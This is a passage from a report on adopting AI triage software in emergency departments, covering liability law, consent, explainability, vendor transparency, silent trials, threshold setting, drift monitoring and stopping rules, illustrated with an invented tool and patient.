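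Two recent changes have made the law harder to interpret. In October 2025 a federal court struck down the 2024 rule's gender identity provisions. HHS stated in the Federal Register (2026) that the other provisions remain in force, and the section on decision tools isn't among those the court removed. In July 2026 HHS (2026) ended *disparate-impact* liability under Title VI, an older civil-rights law that covers race, color and national origin. Disparate impact occurs when a practice unintentionally harms one group more than others. LeadingAge notes that the change took effect immediately and without public comment.

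Unequal triage errors are usually of this unintended kind. For example, Marlow might miss more Black patients in critical condition because their records contain less information, without anyone intending that result. HHS has given up this theory of unintentional discrimination under Title VI, and it is unclear how hard it will press a similar case under Section 1557. Claims based on sex, age or disability rest on other laws. A hospital that finds a gap in error rates and ignores it takes a greater legal risk than one that never intended a gap, because a court could treat the decision to carry on as deliberate.

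The law also limits how a hospital may close a gap between patient groups. Setting a lower threshold for one racial group deliberately treats patients differently by race, which is the hardest kind of discrimination to defend. Different thresholds by age are easier to defend, since ordinary medicine depends on age and the ESI already uses different vital-sign limits for children. Gathering better information about patients avoids the problem. In Europe, the amended AI Act allows the use of personal data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). This will give hospitals that hesitated to check results by ethnicity a stronger legal basis for doing so.

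Regulators already enforce civil-rights law in emergency departments, whether or not AI is involved. HHS (2026) announced an agreement in September with a Pennsylvania hospital over the care of a deaf patient in its emergency department. If staff and a patient can't communicate effectively, a triage tool that relies on what the patient communicates will work from incomplete or incorrect information.

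### Consent or notice

The best argument for asking patients before using software in their triage is that triage can decide whether they live, and some people would object to software influencing that decision. Asking would also respect them as people. The patients most affected, those in danger whose condition isn't obvious, are often awake and able to answer.

The reply is that a choice offered to someone in pain, at a desk with people waiting behind, is barely a choice. Most patients couldn't judge the tool in the time available. Asking also costs time. Suppose 12 patients an hour arrive at random at a desk with one nurse, who spends four minutes with each on average. Under the assumptions of the earlier queue example, they wait 16 minutes for triage. If a consent conversation adds 30 seconds, the wait rises to about 40 minutes:

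(12/15) / (15 − 12) = 0.27 hours, and (12/13.33) / (13.33 − 12) = 0.675 hours.

In these formulas, the nurse can assess 15 patients an hour without the extra conversation and 13.33 with it. Spending half a minute asking each patient for consent could therefore do more harm than many triage errors.

When a tool only advises a nurse, telling patients about it is a better rule than requiring their consent, because a human assesses them either way. If a patient objects, the nurse can easily triage them without the tool. If the software assigns levels alone, the hospital should offer a nurse to anyone who asks. A language model that processes speech at the triage desk captures a private conversation, and states such as California require everyone's permission to record one. A proposed class action filed against Sharp HealthCare in San Diego in November 2025 alleges that its clinicians recorded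 visits with an AI note-taker without valid consent.

### An unexplained but well-tested tool

Amiot and Potier, emergency physicians at a French hospital, argue in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Emergency Medicine* that triage tools' decisions must be explainable. If an opaque system marks a patient as low priority, that patient may wait longer and get less attention. Because nobody can say why the system assigned that priority, staff can't quickly check it and the patient can't dispute it.

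However, doctors gave patients acetaminophen and general anesthetics for decades without fully understanding how the drugs work, because trials showed their effects. Explanations have also done little to help clinicians spot bad advice. By this reasoning, a hospital should choose a tool that catches 85% of critical patients without giving reasons over one that catches 78% and gives them.

No randomized trial of a triage tool exists, so these tools cannot yet be called well-tested in the way drugs are, which weakens the comparison. The two sides also mean different things by "explanation". A patient who asks why they are waiting needs the reason for the decision, and the nurse can give it: normal vital signs, no warning signs in the history, a doctor within two hours. The AI Act gives a right to this kind of explanation, which must cover the tool's role and the main elements of the decision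 but need not cover the model's calculations. A hospital can meet this requirement with an opaque tool, provided the nurse made a real decision and did not rely only on the tool's score.

Amiot and Potier also mention *conformal prediction*, a technique that shows when a tool's answer is uncertain. This may help the nurse more than reasons do. The developer checks what probability the tool gave to each past patient's correct level. If that probability was at least 8% for 95% of them, 8% becomes the cutoff. For a new patient, the tool then lists every level with a probability of 8% or more. A list with only level 4 on it is a firm answer, while a list from 2 to 4 shows the nurse that the answer is uncertain. The list will contain the right level about 95% of the time, provided that new patients resemble the past ones.

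### Commercial secrecy

Companies have a fair case for keeping some details secret. A competitor could copy a published model, and firms that can't protect their work have less reason to pay for clinical studies. Patients could also learn which words move them up the queue.

None of this justifies hiding how well the tool works. To decide whether to buy it, a hospital needs to know which patients the developers trained it on, how many critical patients it missed, and whether the misses were concentrated in one group. The hospital doesn't need the model's code for that, and the company can share these facts in confidence without helping a rival build a similar tool. Outside testing, such as the external study of the Epic Sepsis Model, has also found problems that buyers needed to know about.

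The EU's highest court took a similar position in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), in which a woman asked why an automated credit check had gone against her. The court held that the company had to explain, in terms she could understand, the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data. Handing over a formula would not be enough. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the material to a court or regulator, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation. The ruling concerns automated decisions, so it would apply most clearly to a kiosk that assigns triage levels without a nurse.

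### One death, three possible defendants

Karim, an invented patient, is 71 and speaks mainly Arabic.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Five weeks earlier | Marlow's maker installs an update. Its own tests found that the new version misses more patients over 70 with back or abdominal pain, but the release note leaves this out. |
| 7:10 p.m. | Karim arrives with pain in his side and tries to explain that he fainted at home. The nurse doesn't call an interpreter and types "flank pain." |
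| 7:14 p.m. | Marlow estimates a 1% risk and recommends level 4. The nurse accepts it. |
| 8:15 p.m. | Hospital policy calls for new vital signs after an hour. Nobody is free to take them. |
| 9:20 p.m. | Karim collapses. The main artery in his abdomen has ruptured, and he dies in surgery. |

#### The nurse

In a malpractice case, Karim's family must prove that the nurse fell below the standard of a reasonably careful triage nurse and that this caused his death. The tool's advice is one of the circumstances in which the nurse's conduct is judged, but following it is not a defense in itself. A careful nurse would have used an interpreter, learned about the fainting and suspected a dangerous bleed, which calls for level 2. Some states make such claims harder to win. For emergency care, Texas requires proof of willful and wanton negligence, and Georgia requires proof of gross negligence.

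The hospital normally pays for its employee's negligence, so the nurse is more at risk from the licensing board and, rarely, the criminal courts. In 2022 a Tennessee jury convicted RaDonda Vaught, a nurse, of criminally negligent homicide. She had overridden a medication cabinet and given a patient the wrong drug. The case didn't involve AI, and she made other serious errors, but prosecutors used the cabinet's record of her override against her. Nurses who remember the case may hesitate to overrule a triage tool, even though overruling it was right in Karim's case.

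#### The hospital

The family can also sue the hospital for its own failures. It accepted an update without asking for test results, left the nurse without quick access to an interpreter and broke its own rule on repeat vital signs. The broken rule may be the easiest to prove, since that needs no software expert. Failing to provide quick access to an interpreter could also breach Section 1557, which requires reasonable steps to give people with limited English meaningful access to care.

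The federal Emergency Medical Treatment and Labor Act (EMTALA) requires hospitals that take part in Medicare to give anyone who comes to the emergency department an appropriate screening examination. Triage doesn't count as that examination, whether staff or software performs it, so a hospital that let Marlow send people home from the desk would be taking a serious risk. Courts generally ask whether the hospital screened a patient as it screens others with the same complaint, not how well it did so. Wrongly assigning a patient level 4 is therefore a matter for malpractice law rather than EMTALA, unless staff departed from the usual procedure.

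A long wait can still violate EMTALA. In *Correa v. Hospital San Francisco* (1995), a woman with chest pain took a number at a Puerto Rico emergency department, waited about two hours without an examination, left and died that day. A federal appeals court upheld a $700,000 verdict and treated the delay as a denial of screening. Karim waited about as long, but he had been through triage. His family would argue that a machine's triage score is not so different from a queue number if nobody examines the patient afterward.

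Causation could defeat the claim. Suppose experts agree that prompt care would have given Karim a 45% chance of survival and that the delay cut it to 25%. Under the traditional rule, the family must show that he would probably have survived with proper care. At 45% he probably wouldn't have, so they recover nothing. Massachusetts and some other states compensate for a *lost chance*. If the full loss is worth $1 million, the family receives

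(0.45 − 0.25) × $1,000,000 = $200,000.

Texas and England have rejected this approach for medical negligence. A Boston hospital could therefore have to pay $200,000 for an error by a triage tool, while a Houston hospital might pay nothing for the same error by the same tool.

#### The maker

In the United States, the family would claim that Marlow was defective or that its maker failed to warn of a known danger. The maker may first argue that software isn't a product, a point on which state courts differ. It may also argue that because it sells to professionals, it had to warn only them, not Karim. That second defense fails if the release note hid the problem. In *Lowe v. Cerner* (2022), a federal appeals court allowed a claim that the design of hospital ordering software had contributed to a patient's injury, so such cases can go forward. Amiot and Potier observe that formal precedents on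 AI in emergency medicine are still emerging.

A hospital's contract with the software maker may affect who pays for an error more than the lawsuit does. If a jury puts 30% of the blame on the maker, its share of $200,000 in damages is $60,000. But if the hospital agreed to cover the maker's losses, the hospital may owe the full $200,000. Such clauses give the maker little reason to disclose defects it knows about. Hospitals should refuse to cover losses caused by software defects or by anything the maker knew about and didn't report.

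The EU's revised Product Liability Directive will soon make it easier for European families to seek compensation from the makers of triage software. It applies to products that go on sale after December 9, 2026, and treats software as a product. Manufacturers will be liable for defects, including those introduced by their own updates, without proof of negligence. A court can order a manufacturer to hand over evidence, and can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses or if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The family must still show that the defect probably contributed to the patient's death, unless the court presumes that too. Claims against nurses or hospitals will continue to depend on each country's malpractice law. In 2025, the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability.

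However the law divides liability, the maker bears the most moral responsibility in this story, because only it knew the update was worse for patients like Karim. The nurse also made a mistake, but she had only minutes to decide and didn't know what the update had changed. If an inquiry examined only her decision, she would be disciplined and the faulty update would keep running in every other hospital that uses it.

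### What an investigation would need

HTI-1 offered a starting point for record-keeping. Certified software had to let users export feedback on decision support that included the intervention, the action taken, the user, the date and the location, according to HIMSS. For Karim, those fields would show that a nurse accepted level 4 at 7:14 p.m. They would not show the missing interpreter, the update or the skipped vital signs. Investigators would need all of the following:

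- the data the tool received, with times, later corrections and anything missing
- the risk, the recommended level and the screen exactly as the nurse saw it
- the nurse's own level, if entered first, and the final level with any reason
- the version of the model and its thresholds or, for a language model, its instructions, settings and any documents it looked up
- the maker's test results and release notes for that version, and its messages to the hospital
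- the number of patients waiting, the staff on duty, requests for interpreters and every recheck
- the times of the first examination, scan and treatment
- the training, policies and earlier complaints about the tool

The maker also has to keep a working copy of each old version. Without one, nobody can rerun Karim's data to see whether the previous version would have put him at level 2. Hospitals that use a language model over the internet should find out how long the supplier keeps old models available, because it may retire them within a year or two.

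The AI Act requires hospitals to keep a system's automatic logs for at least six months. That is too short when a patient dies, because families often have two or three years to sue. Keeping triage logs as long as the medical record is safer. The tool's recommendation should also go into the patient's chart, where the family can find it. According to *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule* (Pennic, 2026), a new rule gives US patients access to their records within 15 days. But that right covers the records a hospital uses to make decisions about a patient, so it may not cover a log kept only on the vendor's servers.

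## Testing the tool locally, launching it and knowing when to stop

Published results come from elsewhere and often from an earlier version of the tool, so a hospital has to test its own copy on its own patients. It should start with past records, then run a silent trial, set the threshold, launch in stages and keep monitoring. Measuring sensitivity takes nearly six months in a department with 8,000 visits a month, which is longer than many hospitals plan for. Monitoring results can also be misleading, because a tool that prevents bad outcomes removes the evidence that its predictions were right.

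### The Epic Sepsis Model

More than half of US hospitals use record software from Epic Systems, which released a model in 2018 to warn of sepsis. According to Healthcare Innovation, the model was based on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), the outside test mentioned earlier, found an AUC of 0.63 among University of Michigan patients, and the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases. It also added little to what clinicians already knew. Of 2,552 patients with sepsis, it identified only 183 who had not received timely antibiotics.

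Most of the gap came from definitions. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, researcher Karandeep Singh explains that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and timed its onset from the clinician's response, such as an order for antibiotics. The Michigan team discarded scores that rose only after a clinician had acted. Singh added that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but addressed a different question. Tests of a triage tool can have the same problem if the data include a doctor's orders or a complaint that staff corrected later. The tool would then perform very well on past records but much worse at the triage desk.

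Poor performance extended beyond Michigan. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled results for more than 900,000 patients and found an AUC of 0.65, with differences between hospitals far larger than chance would produce.

In 2022 Epic released a second version, which each hospital can retrain on its own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it in live use at four US health systems that had each retrained it. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and it beat the original at every site. But the score that caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at one health system and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss far more patients than it expected. The model is also unreliable in the first hour, when triage happens,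 unless a blood count is available. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis patients met the criteria for sepsis within that hour and without a blood count.

### Reports to request from the vendor

Three reporting standards help a hospital see what a vendor has and hasn't tested.

| Standard | Type of study | What a complete report reveals |
|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI | Building or testing a prediction model | Where the patients came from, how many had the outcome, calibration, missing data, results by patient group |
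| DECIDE-AI | First small-scale use with real patients | How staff used the tool, what training they had, what went wrong, what the maker changed along the way |
| CONSORT-AI | Randomized trial | The exact version tested, whether it changed during the trial, which input data the trial excluded, an analysis of errors |

*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) lists 27 items to report. One covers how the researchers divided the data between training and testing, which would show whether a headline figure such as the 90% from Lille includes patients the model had already learned from. Another covers how users should handle poor or missing inputs. *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* (Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, 2022), known as DECIDE-AI, covers the period between tests on records and large trials. A vendor with hospitals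 already using its triage tool should be able to produce a DECIDE-AI report.

CONSORT-AI matters because a trial can exclude bad data as well as patients. *Reporting guidelines for clinical trials of artificial intelligence interventions* explains that separate criteria for the data help readers tell whether a tool works only in ideal conditions or also in ordinary ones. For triage, the trial report should describe what happened to patients with no recorded blood pressure. Reviewers have found no randomized trial of AI triage, so no vendor can yet supply a CONSORT-AI report on it.

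These standards cover how a study is reported, not how well it was done. A vendor can comply fully with TRIPOD+AI even if it tested the tool at only one hospital and on too few patients, as long as it reports this.

### Who decides at each step

The calculations below use an invented department that is considering Marlow. It has 8,000 visits a month, and in 120 of them (1.5%) the patient dies or needs intensive care. A safety group runs the process, made up of a triage nurse, an emergency physician, a data analyst and the patient-safety officer. Its chair has the power to switch Marlow off and had no part in choosing it.

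The group writes down its targets before it sees any results, as Duke University's innovation institute does. *Accelerating health system innovation* describes how Duke agrees on measures with clinicians before it builds a model, and tracks alerts per shift and minutes per alert as well as sensitivity. The limits in the table are examples, and each hospital has to set its own.

| Step | Who decides | Result that permits the next step |
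|---|---|---|
| Past local records | Safety group | Marlow finds at least as many critical patients as nurses did, without marking more people urgent |
| Silent trial | Safety group, after ethics or governance review | The same holds on live data, and all inputs arrive for at least 98% of patients |
| Threshold | Senior emergency physicians and triage nurses | Staff can answer the expected flags at the busiest hour |
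| Staged launch | Medical and nursing directors | The comparison rules out a fall of more than 3 points in the share of critical patients found |
| Routine use | Safety group, every month | No stopping rule applies |

### Past records and the silent trial

The analyst runs Marlow on the last 12 months of visits, leaving out any that the maker used for training. The records must show what the nurse entered at triage, without later corrections. A year contains about 1,440 critical patients, enough to estimate sensitivity to within about 2 percentage points. The predicted risks should also add up to about 1,440. Chance could explain a difference of about 75. But if the total is 2,000, the maker should recalibrate the tool on half the records and the analyst should check it on the other half.

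A model that performs well on past records may perform poorly on arriving patients. *The silent trial* describes a model that detected blocked kidneys in infants. Its AUC was 0.90 on past data but 0.50 in a silent trial, no better than guessing. The researchers found that the infants' ages, the side of the affected kidney and the image format had changed. After they corrected for these changes, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further silent trials.

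Smaller drops are common. *DEPLOYR* silently ran 12 models that predict laboratory results, and most scored several points lower than on past records. Some data that looked available in the archive weren't there when the live system needed them. The paper recommends basing the final launch decision on the silent trial's figures. Language software has the same problem. *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* tested its system on 884 clinical notes over three months in 2025, and the system did worse than it had on older notes.

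There is no official method to follow. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 such trials, most of which reported technical measures such as the AUC. Far fewer checked the output against what was actually wrong with the patient. A group called Project CANAIRI is writing guidance, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026). Until that appears, a hospital needs its own written protocol, covering at least these points:

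- The maker freezes the version of the model for the whole trial.
- Nobody caring for patients can see the output.
- The software saves every input, including missing ones, and the time it took to answer.
- Clinicians read the charts of the critical patients whom the tool or the nurse missed.
- The analyst carries out the subgroup audit on the same data.

A silent trial hides the tool's output but still needs permission. In the US, an ethics board usually reviews such a trial by a faster route but must determine whether the software is a medical device, according to *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research‐Part 4*. In an English example, *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, the hospital trust's governance teams approved the silent trial as a service evaluation. The results then went into the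 safety case that NHS standard DCB0160 requires.

#### How long the silent trial should last

To estimate a sensitivity p to within a margin d, with 95% confidence, the trial needs

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

critical patients. For a sensitivity of 80% and a margin of 3 percentage points, that is

3.84 × 0.80 × 0.20 / 0.03² ≈ 683.

Critical patients make up 1.5% of visits, so the test needs about 45,500 visits to include 683 of them, which would take nearly six months in this department. One month would provide only 120 critical patients and a margin of error of 7 percentage points, which is enough to find a broken data feed but not to tell a good tool from a mediocre one.

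The comparison with nurses is somewhat more precise because Marlow and the nurses assess the same patients. If, out of every 100 critical patients, Marlow recognizes 12 whom the nurses miss and misses 7 whom they recognize, it leads by 5 points. With 683 patients, the 95% interval for that lead is about 2 to 8 points. It would be 1 to 9 points if the hospital had tested Marlow and the nurses on different patients.

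Hiding the tool's advice for six months may deprive some patients of useful advice. A hospital can shorten the trial by pooling its results with those of other hospitals that use the same version. It can also stop after two months and accept a margin of 5 points, provided the live results match those from past records and the launch includes a comparison group.

### Setting the threshold and launching in stages

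The hospital should set the threshold using silent-trial data, starting from the ratio of harms that its clinicians have agreed on. A threshold chosen because it performs best on one set of patients usually does a little worse on the next, so the analyst should choose it on the first four months of data and check it on the last two. The physicians and nurses then check whether they can answer all the flags in the busiest hour. If they can't, they have to find more staff or accept a higher threshold and more missed patients. They should record which they chose and why.

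Marlow then goes live for two weeks on weekday day shifts only. The triage nurse in the safety group watches how colleagues use it, and the group reviews every disagreement the next morning. This stage is for finding problems such as a recommendation that appears too late or a menu that nurses misread.

For the next six months, the department switches Marlow on or off each week at random, so that it can compare patients from the same season treated by the same staff. The period includes about 720 critical patients, half of them in each type of week. If nurses recognize 80% of them without Marlow and 83% with it, the 95% interval for the difference is about −3 to +9 points, or somewhat wider if patients in the same week have similar results. One department therefore can't prove a gain of 3 points, but it can rule out a large loss. Hospitals that want proof of benefit will have to run the comparison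 together.

### Monitoring for missed patients

*From Algorithm to Bedside* (August 2026) warns that most clinical AI tools in use are never systematically re-evaluated, and that re-evaluation rarely has funding. The hospital should budget for an analyst's time before it signs the contract.

Suppose nurses using Marlow miss 17% of critical patients after the launch, or 20.4 a month. Chance makes the monthly number vary, with a standard deviation of

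√(120 × 0.17 × 0.83) ≈ 4.1.

A common rule is to raise an alarm when misses reach three standard deviations above the average, which here means 33 a month. Chance alone would trigger this alarm only about once in 30 years, but it is slow to detect a real problem. If sensitivity falls from 83% to 78%, the average rises to 26.4 misses a month, and only about one month in eleven will reach 33. By the time the alarm sounds, nurses will typically have missed about 66 more patients than they would have at the old rate.

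A *cumulative sum chart* detects the change sooner because it remembers earlier months. Each month, the analyst adds the number of misses to a running total and subtracts 23, which is about halfway between the normal 20.4 and the worrying 26.4. The total never goes below zero:

new total = max(0, old total + misses − 23)

| Month | Critical patients missed | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 2 |
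| 2 | 27 | 6 |
| 3 | 24 | 7 |
| 4 | 29 | 13 |
| 5 | 26 | 16 |

No month in the table comes near 33, but the total passes 15 in the fifth month. With a limit of 15, the chart detects a fall to 78% in about five months on average, compared with eleven for the simple rule, and false alarms are about as rare. A limit of 8 shortens detection to about three months but produces a false alarm roughly once every three years. The hospital can use both limits, reviewing patients' charts when the total passes 8 and switching the tool off when it passes 15. Switching off a tool that works also harms patients. If Marlow raises sensitivity by 4.3 points, as may have happened with TriageGO, a month without it means about five more missed patients.

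Some faults show up within a day, before any outcomes are known. If Marlow normally rates a quarter of the 263 daily patients as urgent, or about 66, the count will rarely fall below 45 or rise above 87 by chance. If only 20 patients are rated urgent one day, a vital sign has probably stopped reaching the software.

The hospital should also periodically repeat the full test on recent records. The Paragon Health Institute, a US policy group, proposes retesting AI devices at gradually longer intervals, to catch unstable products early and reduce the work needed for stable ones.

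### Why performance drifts

Drift is a change in a tool's performance as patients, records or practice change. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* argues that every model has an expiration date, which is usually unstated. *Key Technology Considerations in Developing and Deploying Machine Learning Models* describes three causes of drift that require different responses.

The tool's inputs can change, for example when a nursing home opens nearby or when the hospital replaces its menu of complaints and the new one leaves out "chest tightness". If the change is in the records, the maker may only need to fix how the old terms map to the new ones.

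**The outcome becomes more or less common.** In *An artificial intelligence system for predicting the deterioration of COVID-19 patients*, 10.1% of examinations in a silent run in May and June 2020 were followed by deterioration within four days, compared with 20.3% in the earlier test data. A model calibrated to the earlier rate would have predicted about twice as many cases as occurred. Recalibration can often correct this.

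**The same inputs come to predict different outcomes.** The intensive care unit may start admitting patients it used to send to a ward, or a new treatment may make a condition less dangerous. The maker then has to retrain the model, and the hospital has to test it again.

Nurses can cause drift too. If they learn that the word "severe" raises the recommended level, they may use it more often, making it less predictive.

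Sudden drift can be a reason to stop. In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital deactivated the Epic model's alerts because the pandemic had changed its patients so much that many alerts were spurious.

### How the tool corrupts its own evidence

Suppose 120 patients a month would need intensive care or die if Marlow's warnings did not lead to earlier treatment. Nurses using Marlow mark 100 of them as urgent and miss 20, a sensitivity of 83%. If prompt treatment keeps 20 of the 100 out of intensive care, the records will show only 100 critical patients, of whom nurses marked 80 as urgent. Measured sensitivity falls to 80% because care improved, even though triage was no worse.

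*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) simulated this effect. When a model's warnings raised the chance of treatment by 16 percentage points, its measured sensitivity was off by about 40%, although its true performance hadn't changed. A hospital could therefore retrain or abandon a tool because its warnings had led to effective treatment.

The number of missed patients is a safer measure than the share. In the example, the number stays at 20 because the early treatment went to patients whom nurses had already marked as urgent. The running total above therefore counts misses. If the department gets busier, the analyst should adjust the 23 for the number of visits rather than the number of critical patients. This still assumes that the other patients receive the same care as before. If Marlow's flags push them further back in the queue,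 more of them may become critical, and the count will rightly rise.

Using the tool can also make its predictions look more accurate than they are. A doctor who sees level 2 on the screen may order more tests and choose intensive care more readily, and the prediction is then counted as correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that sepsis alerts may have prompted the orders that their study used to define sepsis.

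A stable AUC does not show that a tool is safe either. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy only to the cancer patients with the longest predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumors lose the treatment, although they would have benefited most, and they die sooner. Because the model had predicted short survival for these patients, it appears as accurate as before. The researchers also prove that a model that is well calibrated both before and after its launch has changed nothing, at least in the simple situation they analyze.

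The cleanest remedy is to keep hiding the output for some patients, chosen at random. Ansari and colleagues point out that this becomes harder to justify once the tool is part of normal care. It is also slow, since hiding Marlow's advice for 10% of patients would provide only 144 critical patients a year, and a margin of 6.5 points. Their alternative is to estimate how much the extra treatment reduces bad outcomes and correct the figures accordingly, but the correction depends on the accuracy of that estimate. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) describes a cumulative chart designed for the problem, but in simulations the chart becomes less effective as clinicians trust the tool more.

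Most hospitals will find chart review more practical. Each month, two clinicians could read 50 randomly chosen charts, with the outcome and Marlow's answer removed, and assign a triage level based on what the nurse knew at the desk. Their judgment would not depend on whether treatment later succeeded.

### Outages, updates and incidents

In May 2024, a ransomware attack cut the US hospital group Ascension off from its electronic records for weeks. To prepare for outages, a department that uses Marlow needs printed ESI charts at every triage desk and a rule that the nurse assigns the level alone if no answer appears within 10 seconds. The screen should then read "no recommendation available", because if a tool only flags undertriage, staff could mistake a blank screen for a finding that the patient was not undertriaged. The analyst should record the start and end of each outage and exclude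 visits during that time from the monitoring.

Partial failures are more dangerous than complete ones because the tool keeps giving results. If the blood-pressure feed breaks and the software fills the gap with a normal value, a patient in shock looks healthier than they are. Marlow should not give a triage level when an essential input is missing.

Every update, even one the maker calls minor, needs a test before it is used on patients. The analyst runs the old and new versions on the past year's records and looks at the patients on whom they differ. Suppose the new version finds 30 critical patients whom the old one missed, and misses 50 whom the old one found. Sensitivity drops by only 1.4 percentage points, too little to detect by estimating each version's sensitivity separately. But if the versions were equally sensitive, a split as uneven as 50 to 30 would occur only about one time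 in 30. Reading the charts of the 50 newly missed patients might also reveal a pattern, such as the older patients with back or abdominal pain in Karim's case.

The FDA lets makers include a *predetermined change control plan* in a device application. The plan lists the changes the maker expects to make, how it will test each one and what result is acceptable. Once the FDA has authorized the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application. The EU's AI Act has a similar provision for systems that continue to learn. A hospital can learn from such a plan what changes to expect, but not whether an update suits its own patients. A tool sold without clearance has no such plan, so the contract should give the hospital 30 days' notice of any update, both the old and new versions for testing, and the right to refuse the update or go back to the previous version. If the tool is built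 on an outside company's language model, the same terms should cover any change of model or instructions.

Incident reports can reveal faults that are too rare to affect monthly totals. Staff should be able to file one in under a minute, including for near misses. If a nurse placed a critical patient at levels 3 to 5 and Marlow's output agreed, the case should automatically go to the safety group for review. The group should save the logs the same day and send the case to the maker. Reports to regulators follow the rules described earlier, and UK staff can also use the MHRA's Yellow Card scheme.

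### Stopping rules

*Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a July 2026 review, found little direct evidence on how hospitals monitor, adapt or retire their models. A weak tool can stay in use for years. In August 2025, more than 100 organizations were still using the original Epic model, four years after the Michigan study and three years after the second version came out. Stopping is easier if the hospital has agreed on the conditions for it before the launch, when nobody has to defend the purchase.

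| Event | Who acts | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Marlow shows another patient's data or gives levels without an essential input | Charge nurse | Switch it off immediately |
| The daily number of urgent ratings leaves its normal range | Analyst on call | Check the inputs within an hour, and switch Marlow off if there is no explanation |
| The maker changes the version without notice | Patient-safety officer | Switch it off until the old version is back or the new one has passed |
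| Marlow's advice contributes to a death or serious injury | Patient-safety officer | Switch it off the same day, and restart only for patients the fault can't affect |
| The running total of misses reaches 8 | Safety group | Read the charts of all missed patients within two weeks |
| The running total reaches 15 | Safety group | Switch it off, unless the charts point clearly to another cause |
| Staff fail to answer more than one flag in ten on time for a month | Medical and nursing directors | Add staff or raise the threshold, and switch the flags off if the next month is no better |
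| The staged launch can't rule out a fall of more than 3 points | Medical and nursing directors | Extend the comparison once, then withdraw the tool |
| After a year, the hospital can't show fewer misses, shorter waits or less work | Medical and nursing directors | Let the contract end |

The AI Act will also require European hospitals to suspend a high-risk system if they have reason to think it endangers patients' health, and to inform the provider and the authorities.

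The charge nurse can switch Marlow off without permission. On that day, a nurse reassesses everyone in the waiting room at levels 3 to 5, starting with patients whose level Marlow had lowered. Only the safety group can switch Marlow back on, and the group should first have a written explanation of the fault, a successful test on past records and two weeks of silent running. If nobody finds the cause of the fault within 30 days, the hospital withdraws the tool.
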